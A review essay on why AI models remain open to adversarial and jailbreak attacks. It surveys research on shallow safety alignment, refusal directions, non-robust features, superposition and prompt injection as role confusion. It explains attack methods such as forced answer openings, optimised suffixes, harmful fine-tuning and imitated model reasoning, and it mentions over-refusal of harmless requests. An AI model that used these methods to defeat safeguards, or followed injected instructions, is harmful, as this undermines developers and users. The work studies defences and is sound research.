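# Why large AI models remain vulnerable to adversarial and jailbreak attacks

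## The question and the attacks behind it

People can design inputs that make large AI models fail. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a model misidentify what the photograph shows, and a carefully worded request can get a chatbot to give an answer that its developers trained it to withhold. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade and still disagree about why they work. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) list this question among the field's open challenges in *Safety at Scale*, a survey of 706 papers last revised in April 2026.

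The attacks work against four kinds of model. A vision model takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. A language model, such as a chatbot, takes text and continues it. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, usually images and text. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by a written description.

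An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. For example, a model may label an altered photograph of a cat as guacamole, even though it still looks like a cat to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that caused models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

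A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its training taught it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a way to phrase a request so that a school's tutoring chatbot gives out homework answers, which it was trained never to do. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides text in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows that text as if the user had written it. If a traveller asks an assistant to compare five hotels, the assistant might rank one first because that hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to do so.

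### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Later training on selected material turns it into a useful chatbot. The part of that training that trains it to refuse harmful requests is called *safety training*, or "safety alignment" in many of the papers.

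While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. To find out what information these contain, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on them. If a probe can tell from the activations alone whether a request was harmful, then they contain information about harmfulness, but the model may not use it. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) illustrates this with Word2Vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers. Arithmetic on those lists can get from "Cambodia" to "Cambodian" by analogy with "Switzerland" and "Swiss", so the lists contain information about nationality, but this doesn't show that the information drives anything the program does. Several of the experiments on jailbreaks depend on this distinction between containing information and using it.

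Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve its purpose. An *adaptive attack* is one that a researcher has revised until it works against a particular defence. A defence tested only against older attacks has not had a hard test.

### A question older than chatbots

Work on slipping messages past spam filters goes back at least to 2004, but the puzzle in its present form dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a classifier fail. They found the change by searching for whatever would most increase the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. An accident in the training of one network should not carry over to another, so this second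 result, more than the first, suggests a common cause.

Researchers soon settled on a standard version of the problem. Take an image *x* with correct label *y*, a model *f*, and a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change and *ε* caps it. A common choice is to let no pixel move by more than 8/255, that is, eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. Because pixel values vary almost continuously, the attacker can use calculus to work out which way to nudge each one. The model is robust at *x* if no permitted *δ* changes its answer.

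This problem is deliberately narrow. A model that solves it may still be fooled by a larger or different change, but no model is secure without solving it. Researchers have still not done so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) called the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large". On tasks where a model was more accurate than any human, an attacker could often reduce it to random guessing. The paper added that people who see an image only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved, as did its 2026 revision, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

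### What language models changed

Rando and colleagues argue more broadly that the move to language models made a hard problem worse, starting with its definition. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when a small change to the image produces a wrong label. The change must be small because the right answer depends on the input. If someone swaps the cat for a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A language model is supposed never to give a harmful answer, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes that would let them compare two defences on equal terms. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also retrain it or delete parts of it. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and there is no agreed standard for whether an attack has revealed a weakness when the model merely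 repeats a dangerous passage that the attacker supplied.

Some researchers argue that a chatbot may be easier to defend than an image classifier, because a classifier must keep recognising guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can break a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and ask for them one at a time. Their reply seems right to me, because a rule against an output is only as clear as the definition of what counts as that output.

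The success of an attack is also harder to measure on a chatbot than on a classifier. A researcher testing a classifier compares two labels, but a chatbot's answer has to be read and judged for harm, a job researchers now mostly give to another language model. These judges are open to attack themselves, and they often count any answer short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is useless. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence runs the same judge internally, blocks whatever it flags, and is therefore guaranteed a perfect safety score. A model that refuses everything also scores well. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams testing the "same" chatbot a month apart may be testing different systems. These problems make attack success rates hard to compare across papers, and Ma and colleagues add that the rate ignores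 how severe a failure is.

### What the survey claims and what it asks

Ma and colleagues write that language models are vulnerable because they rely on statistical patterns rather than "genuine semantic understanding". They do not test this claim in their survey, and they cite only Titus to support it.

Titus's philosophical argument starts from the premise that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states explain what it does. People use words systematically, so statistics about which words occur together reflect what the words mean, and a model that tracks only these statistics will still produce sensible text. Titus concludes that, since the statistics are enough to explain the behaviour, there is no need to credit the model with understanding. The argument extends to systems that make images from text. But Titus is concerned with what understanding requires,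 not with explaining attacks. A footnote sets aside these models' behavioural failings, with the remark that the statistical account is better placed to explain them.

Even if Titus is right, the survey's diagnosis is incomplete. A model that lacks understanding lacks it on every input, including the many it handles correctly, so this lack cannot by itself explain why one wording gets past a refusal and a near-identical one does not. Vassilev and colleagues' observation that attacks exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning is also too general, because every machine learning system has that nature. An explanation needs to identify the patterns a model relies on and show that attacks exploit them.

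Ma and colleagues ask whether the discrete nature of text makes language models more or less robust than vision models. The question is hard to answer partly because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the gradient-based methods that find adversarial images work poorly on text. Rando and colleagues, drawing on work from 2024, report that people found stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated searches did. An automated search that finds no attack therefore doesn't show that the model is robust, because the search may be too weak.

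In their survey, Ma and colleagues assert that the image components of multimodal models are sensitive to small changes in pixels, and the language components to particular characters, words or prompts. They leave open how a weakness in one affects the other and whether the number of tokens from each source matters. They are more confident about diffusion models, which they say produce harmful or unsuitable pictures because training concentrates on pixels and leaves the models with a poor grasp of the text they receive. They propose improving the models' language ability. However, people still jailbreak language models, which have far more of that ability, and Ma and colleagues concede that the improvement could open new routes of attack.

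Ma and colleagues claim that safety training is not a cure-all and point to successful attacks on GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. They describe identifying the mechanisms inside the network that limit safety training as an open problem.

### What an explanation would have to do

The survey recommends asking why each new attack succeeds or fails, what previously unknown weakness it exposes, and whether other types of model share that weakness. Similar questions are good tests of an explanation.

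A good explanation should predict which attacks will work and which will not, ideally before anyone has tried them, because almost any explanation can be made to fit a jailbreak afterward. A good explanation should also identify a change that removes the weakness. If a particular learned behavior is the cause, training it away should stop the attacks that depend on it, even after attackers adapt. Finally, the explanation should cover more than one kind of model. This test is the least decisive because adversarial images and jailbreaks may have different causes, so an explanation that fails for image models could still be correct for chatbots.

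There are four competing views on why large AI models remain vulnerable and whether this can be fixed. The first is that safety training changes too little, altering mainly the first few tokens of an answer, which is known as shallow safety alignment. The second is that models rely on cues an attacker can imitate, such as faint patterns in an image or the style of text that normally comes from a trusted source. The third is that some vulnerability is unavoidable, which its defenders support with theorems. The fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that better engineering can solve the problem. The main evidence for it is that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for the average attack, but they see barely any improvement against the worst one, which matters because a determined attacker needs only one attack that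 works.

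## The view that safety training changes too little

Safety training adds refusals to a base model that can already answer almost any request. Some researchers think this training changes the base model too little, and that jailbreaks work by recovering its original behavior.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early account of this kind, proposes two ways in which safety training fails. In *competing objectives*, an attacker exploits conflicts between the things developers train a chatbot to do, which include predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Some attacks, for instance, ask the model to begin its answer agreeably. Training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal then becomes improbable because refusals rarely follow agreeable openings in ordinary text. In *mismatched generalisation*, an attacker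 exploits the fact that the base model learned from far more varied text than safety training contains. The model may therefore be able to follow a request written in a rare encoding that no refusal example used.

Wei and colleagues tested whether both ideas could predict successful attacks by using them to design new ones. The attacks drew an on-topic answer to more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on leading models of early 2023, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. When the researchers replaced an agreeable opening with a neutral one, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. They did not score the answers for accuracy, and the models are long out of date. Their argument about scale has held up better. A larger model trained on the same conflicting objectives still has the conflict, and it can also follow requests in more forms, all of which safety training has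 to cover.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this competition inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot from Meta. They examined its *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A few heads supported refusal and a few others supported continuing the text. Amplifying three of the refusal heads cut one attack's success rate from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three of the continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2%. But the researchers stopped every answer after 32 tokens, so their result mostly concerns how an answer starts.

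### Shallow safety alignment

The start of the answer may be most of what safety training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model at each token of an answer, using *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the divergence at position *k* is

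*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *π*ₐ(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) · log [ *π*ₐ(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / *π*ᵦ(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ],

where *π*ₐ is the safety-trained model, *π*ᵦ the base model, *y*₍<ₖ₎ the answer up to that point, and *v* runs over every token that could come next. If the two models agree, *D*ₖ is zero. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that does not. Raising the refusing token's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a divergence of about 2.65 (with natural logarithms), while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 gives about 0.005.

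Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models predicted the next words much as the base models did.

They then tried the reverse, making base models open their answers with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models can evidently finish a refusal that someone else has started, so safety training can look successful even if it teaches only the opening.

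A small calculation shows the risk. Suppose that a harmful opening has probability 0.001 and that the rest of the harmful answer, given that opening, has probability 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which looks safe in testing. But some software lets a user write the first words of the model's answer, which makes the opening certain and raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.9. Even without such software, someone who draws 1,000 answers at random has a 63% chance of seeing the opening at least once.

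The same weakness appears when someone *fine-tunes* a model, that is, trains it further on a small set of examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When they used a version of fine-tuning that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the share reached only 4.6%, against 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. This is good evidence that the early tokens matter causally, but as a defence, the method only helps a company that controls the fine-tuning.

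### How far a deeper remedy goes

If shallowness is the cause, deeper training should stop the attacks. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 *recovery examples*, in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them along with ordinary instructions. In a standard test of usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The attack success rates changed as follows.

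| Attack | Requests from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer forced | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the answer forced | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

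An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search finds and adds to the end of a request, usually to make an agreeable opening more likely. The remedy halved the success of these suffixes on HEx-PHI. If shallowness were the only cause of the weakness, the remedy should have stopped them about as well as it stopped forced openings. Shallowness explains part of the weakness, so the call for deeper alignment in *Safety at Scale* addresses a real problem. The rest could have a different cause, or 256 examples may have been too few.

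Models can also begin to fail late in an answer, even after a long refusal, so depth alone is not enough. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful text at any point in its answer. The success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The 2.5% can't be compared directly with the 18.4% above because the two tests used different requests, but the result suggests that better recovery training can remove much of the vulnerability that the earlier remedy left.

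### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the reason is that people who write example answers for training don't begin to help with something harmful and then refuse halfway. Qi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives scores for them, rarely covers this case either. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

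Lyu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment. A token that the model already predicts confidently produces little gradient because there is little to correct. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest.

To make this precise, they suppose that beyond some point in the answer the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − *ε*. The gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than

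*C*√(2*ε*),

where *C* caps how strongly the parameters can move the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If *ε* is 0.005, so that the model is at least 99.5% sure of each token, the factor √(2*ε*) is 0.1. The later tokens can then contribute only a small adjustment.

But real models' predictions are much less certain than that. In the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and settled at around 0.5. At *ε* = 0.5 the factor is 1, and the bound constrains nothing. The step that turns scores into probabilities already keeps this gradient at or below *C*/2, whatever the probabilities are. Lyu and colleagues accept that their data support only a "soft" version of the assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for one exact token when several other wordings would do.

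The informal version of the argument is more convincing than the theorem. Under the usual training loss, the gradient on a correct token's score has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.5 gets about half the gradient of one the model did not expect at all. That would make training favour the opening of a refusal, although a long refusal contains many tokens the model already partly expects, and their effects could add up.

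Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, explain the same pattern differently. On their account, the model still has more to learn at later tokens, but the training signal there is too weak for it to learn fully. An early token affects the prediction of every token after it, so many terms of the training loss depend on it, whereas few or none depend on a late token beyond its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence from the base model of about 1.8 early in an answer and 0.5 later.

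Bach and colleagues look for unfinished learning by finding tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model. Penalising these tokens as the model wrote cut the success rate of forced openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention clearly works, but the tokens are a doubtful sign of unfinished learning. Because probabilities sum to one, any training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, so such tokens will always exist. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation and formatting. More of the tokens also appeared early in answers to harmful requests (45) than late (35), although safety training supposedly did the most at the early positions.

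Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on ordinary refusals, and attacks that forced the first 25 tokens of an answer still succeeded 75.3% of the time. With recovery examples built from the same safety data, the rate was 3.8%. This would be expected if the model could already predict ordinary refusals and had little left to learn from them. The result doesn't rule out the incomplete-learning account, since Bach and colleagues would also change how the model trains on later tokens rather than just repeat the old examples.

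In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use the shallowness of safety training to the defender's advantage. They trained models to open every reply with an assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. Under attacks spread over several messages, this raised the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 59.9% to 90.4%, but the share was only 58.5% on a set of conversations written by human attackers. The trained model also refused 20.4% of harmless requests on one test, up from 10.0%.

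An early decision to refuse or comply only helps if it is the right one. The theory of shallow alignment explains why little stops a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun, but not why the model begins one in response to a reworded request when nobody has forced its opening words.

### Inside the model, before the answer begins

Researchers have studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a particular pattern of change, such as the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each chatbot they studied. Removing it from the activations largely disabled refusal of harmful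 requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) complicates the simple explanation that the refusal direction represents harmfulness and a jailbreak hides the harm. Information about harmfulness appeared at the last token of the user's request, while information about refusal appeared slightly later, at the end of the formatting that follows every request. To separate the two, the researchers added a question to harmless requests asking whether they could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

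A reader objected that "no" here is an answer, not a refusal. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may only bring out the words models use to refuse, which would fit the idea that safety training works near the surface. They also found jailbreaks that suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. *HARC* (2026) extends this finding to several classes of attack, which suppress one signal or the other before the model writes its first token.

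In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the split to individual attention heads in two Llama chatbots. They kept only cases in which the model refused a plain request but answered a disguised version of it. Under attack, certain heads in the early layers became less active and others in the middle layers became more active. Both effects came from the text the attacker had added, since the original request affected the two groups of heads in much the same way. When the researchers suppressed eight of the early heads, Llama-3-8B went from refusing practically every plain harmful request to answering 95.0% of them. When they suppressed 21 random heads instead, it answered only 4.0%.

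Suppressing a few early heads is enough to stop refusal, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real attack works this way. The word "robust" also overstates the strength of the surviving signal. Under attack, average activation in the middle layers fell to 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Switching off the middle-layer heads that had become more active reduced it by only a further 18% and 14%, so much of the signal must come from elsewhere.

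Even so, enough information about harm remains in the activations to be useful. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads them. At telling harmful requests from harmless ones on one set of attacks, the refusals of the small model Gemma-2B scored 0.270 out of 1, while the detector scored 0.976 using the same model's activations. The model had the information but did not use it to refuse. In attacks like these, the model probably does represent the harm, but safety training seems to have left the link between harmfulness and refusal too easy to break.

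*HARC* tries to strengthen that link by training the two signals to rise together, both while the model reads the request and while it writes the answer. The paper reports a better balance of safety, ability and usefulness than six other methods.

### One mechanism or many

The single refusal direction now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request was unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a common core and vary in style.

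Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that different jailbreaks may succeed through different internal changes. A role-play may affect the model differently from a translated request, and one strategy may work for some kinds of harm but not others. They therefore try to explain one jailbreak at a time, using a method called LOCA. It starts with a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, breaks the model's activations down into simpler patterns that could explain the difference. LOCA copies one pattern at one token from the refused request into the jailbreak, recalculates which copy would do most to restore the refusal, and repeats this until the model refuses again.

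For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took about six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In one role-play jailbreak, two changes in a middle layer were enough: strengthening a pattern that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The attack had apparently made a dangerous request look more like a programming task.

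This is a plausible explanation of one jailbreak, but an average of six changes doesn't show that different jailbreaks need different changes. The interpretations are also shaky. In an early layer, the change that finally restored refusal strengthened a pattern associated with harmless questions. One would expect the opposite, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread it. LOCA mostly counts a refusal as restored when the first token matches, so it measures how an answer opens more than what follows. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cause, such as a model's confusion about who wrote a piece of text.

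An experiment that examined only the models' behavior also provides evidence that weaknesses vary. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

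Two safety-trained copies of the same base model had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for copies of different base models trained on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of pairs of models from different training runs on the same data.

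This supports the view that safety training changes too little, because chance effects of a base model's training survive safety training and help determine which jailbreaks work. It also limits what any general explanation can predict about a particular model. But a correlation of 0.811 is high. Most models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply when the strongest jailbreak templates are used, and this shared pattern needs a common explanation. Chang and colleagues found a gap of similar size when they switched to other safety examples. They did not try a different method of safety training, so a method that changes the base model more might remove the differences.

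## The view that models rely on cues an attacker can imitate

Separately trained models may share weaknesses because they learn to rely on the same cues. A cue can predict the right answer well on ordinary inputs and still be easy for an attacker to fake. Researchers first developed this idea for images, where they can measure exactly how much an attacker has changed the input.

### Many small changes that add up

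Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a label. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most *ε*. The best attack raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. With *n* input values and an average weight of size *m*, the score then rises by

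*ε* × *m* × *n*.

The change to each value stays tiny, but the total grows with the number of values.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by about 5.9. In a standard two-label classifier, that is enough to raise the probability of the wrong label from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 in size, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.015. This is why a classifier can cope with ordinary noise and still fail on a designed change.

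Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable, because developers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. As evidence, they showed that an attacker could work out in a single step the direction in which to change an input. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, although the changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range. Training on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

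*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and compute a different linear function in each. On a strict reading of the linear account, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the network's output changed slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong to me, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But the linear account doesn't explain what the network was using all those pixels for.

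### Patterns people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that image classifiers use faint patterns that predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, and robust if this average stays positive after the attacker's worst permitted change to each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

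To test this, researchers altered each photograph in a training set just enough for a standard classifier to mislabel it, then gave it the classifier's wrong label. For example, they labeled an altered photograph of a dog "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random in this version, so traces of visible features might have helped a little. In a stricter version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible shapes would learn the wrong answers, but the network still scored 43.7%. It had evidently learned something useful for identifying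 cats from changes that no person would recognise as catlike.

Non-robust features also help explain why one attack can fool several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network, as one would expect if the networks all picked up the same faint patterns.

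However, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Another researcher had already built some that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights.

### Features that share space

A rival account puts the weakness in the way a network stores features. A layer of a network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by *superposition*, which means storing them along directions that overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. When the network reads feature *j*, it gets

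*a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ), summed over every other feature *i*,

where *a*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i*, **v**ᵢ is its direction, and **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ measures the overlap. The sum is unwanted interference. It is usually small because an ordinary input activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

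Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. They could not control its superposition, so they compared ordinary versions with versions trained to resist attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the resistant versions more accurately, and the researchers took this as a sign of less superposition. But sparse autoencoders are an uncertain guide to what a network stores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders whose directions barely change from their random starting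 values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack on toy networks from the arrangement of the networks' features. A standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they strengthened the correlations in the training data, separately trained networks arranged their features alike, and the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

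They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

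Both accounts may be right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learned something true from the relabelled images because the attacks had activated mixtures of useful features. The toy experiments can't settle the matter, because Stevinson and colleagues designed their task so that, in a network with enough room for every feature, any change that altered the prediction also altered the right answer. The task therefore contained none of the faint, reversible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. A better test would be to give a network enough room for every feature in real photographs and see whether attacks still work.

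### Text that sounds like a trusted source

A chatbot receives all its input as a single stream of tokens, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier reasoning and any web page it has fetched. Software divides this stream with *role tags*, which mark each part as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each part has. A model should follow a user's instructions, but treat a web page as data and ignore any instructions in it. Attackers can write whatever they like on a web page, but they usually can't insert a real tag.

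Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of a text mainly from how it sounds. To test this, they needed a probe that detected only the effect of the role tags. In real conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn either cue. They instead put each of a set of neutral web passages inside five different role tags and trained the probe to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only what the tags changed.

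They applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. After they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the passages that sounded like reasoning scored 85% again, and the probe gave them a 2% probability of being user text.

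The result also held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as the output of a tool, as in a prompt injection. In four models, the probe still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

The researchers then tried adding text to harmful requests that imitated the reasoning of a model that had already decided to comply. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, this attack worked about 60% of the time, while plain requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time. Absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as plausible ones, so the argument itself was apparently not what made the models comply. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the words and phrasing typical of the model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

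Before the model had written anything, the probe's reading predicted which attacks would work. The success rate rose from 9% among the attempts with the lowest readings to 90% among those with the highest. Part of this rise repeats the previous result, because the comparison pooled the imitations with their reworded versions. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers hid one command in web pages, varied the surrounding text that stated where the command came from, and measured how strongly the model represented the command as user text. As that reading increased, the success rate rose from 2% to 70%. Higher readings predicted more success even among versions that all attributed the command to the user.

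Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", that is, in the model's activations. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that style affects the signal their probe reads more than the tag does. The model may still represent the true tag elsewhere, and a probe trained on examples in which tag and style disagree might find it. The signal also predicts the model's behaviour, but changing the signal without changing the words would test more directly whether it causes that behaviour.

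### Whether the architecture or the training is at fault

Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a longer write-up that leading closed models now mostly resist imitation reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount text that sounds like their own reasoning, but still can't reliably identify where it came from. If so, the models may also discount their real reasoning, which could mislead people who read it to predict what a model will do.

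Training can improve a model's results on safety tests while making it less sensitive to whether text comes from the system or the user. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to give system instructions priority over user messages. They then added a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions, either to the system instructions or to the user's message. The sentence should carry more weight in the system instructions. Before the training, the model refused 74% of the time when the sentence was there and 100% of the time when it was in the user's message. Afterwards, it refused more than 99% of the time in both cases. It had apparently learned to recognise a suspicious sentence wherever it appeared.

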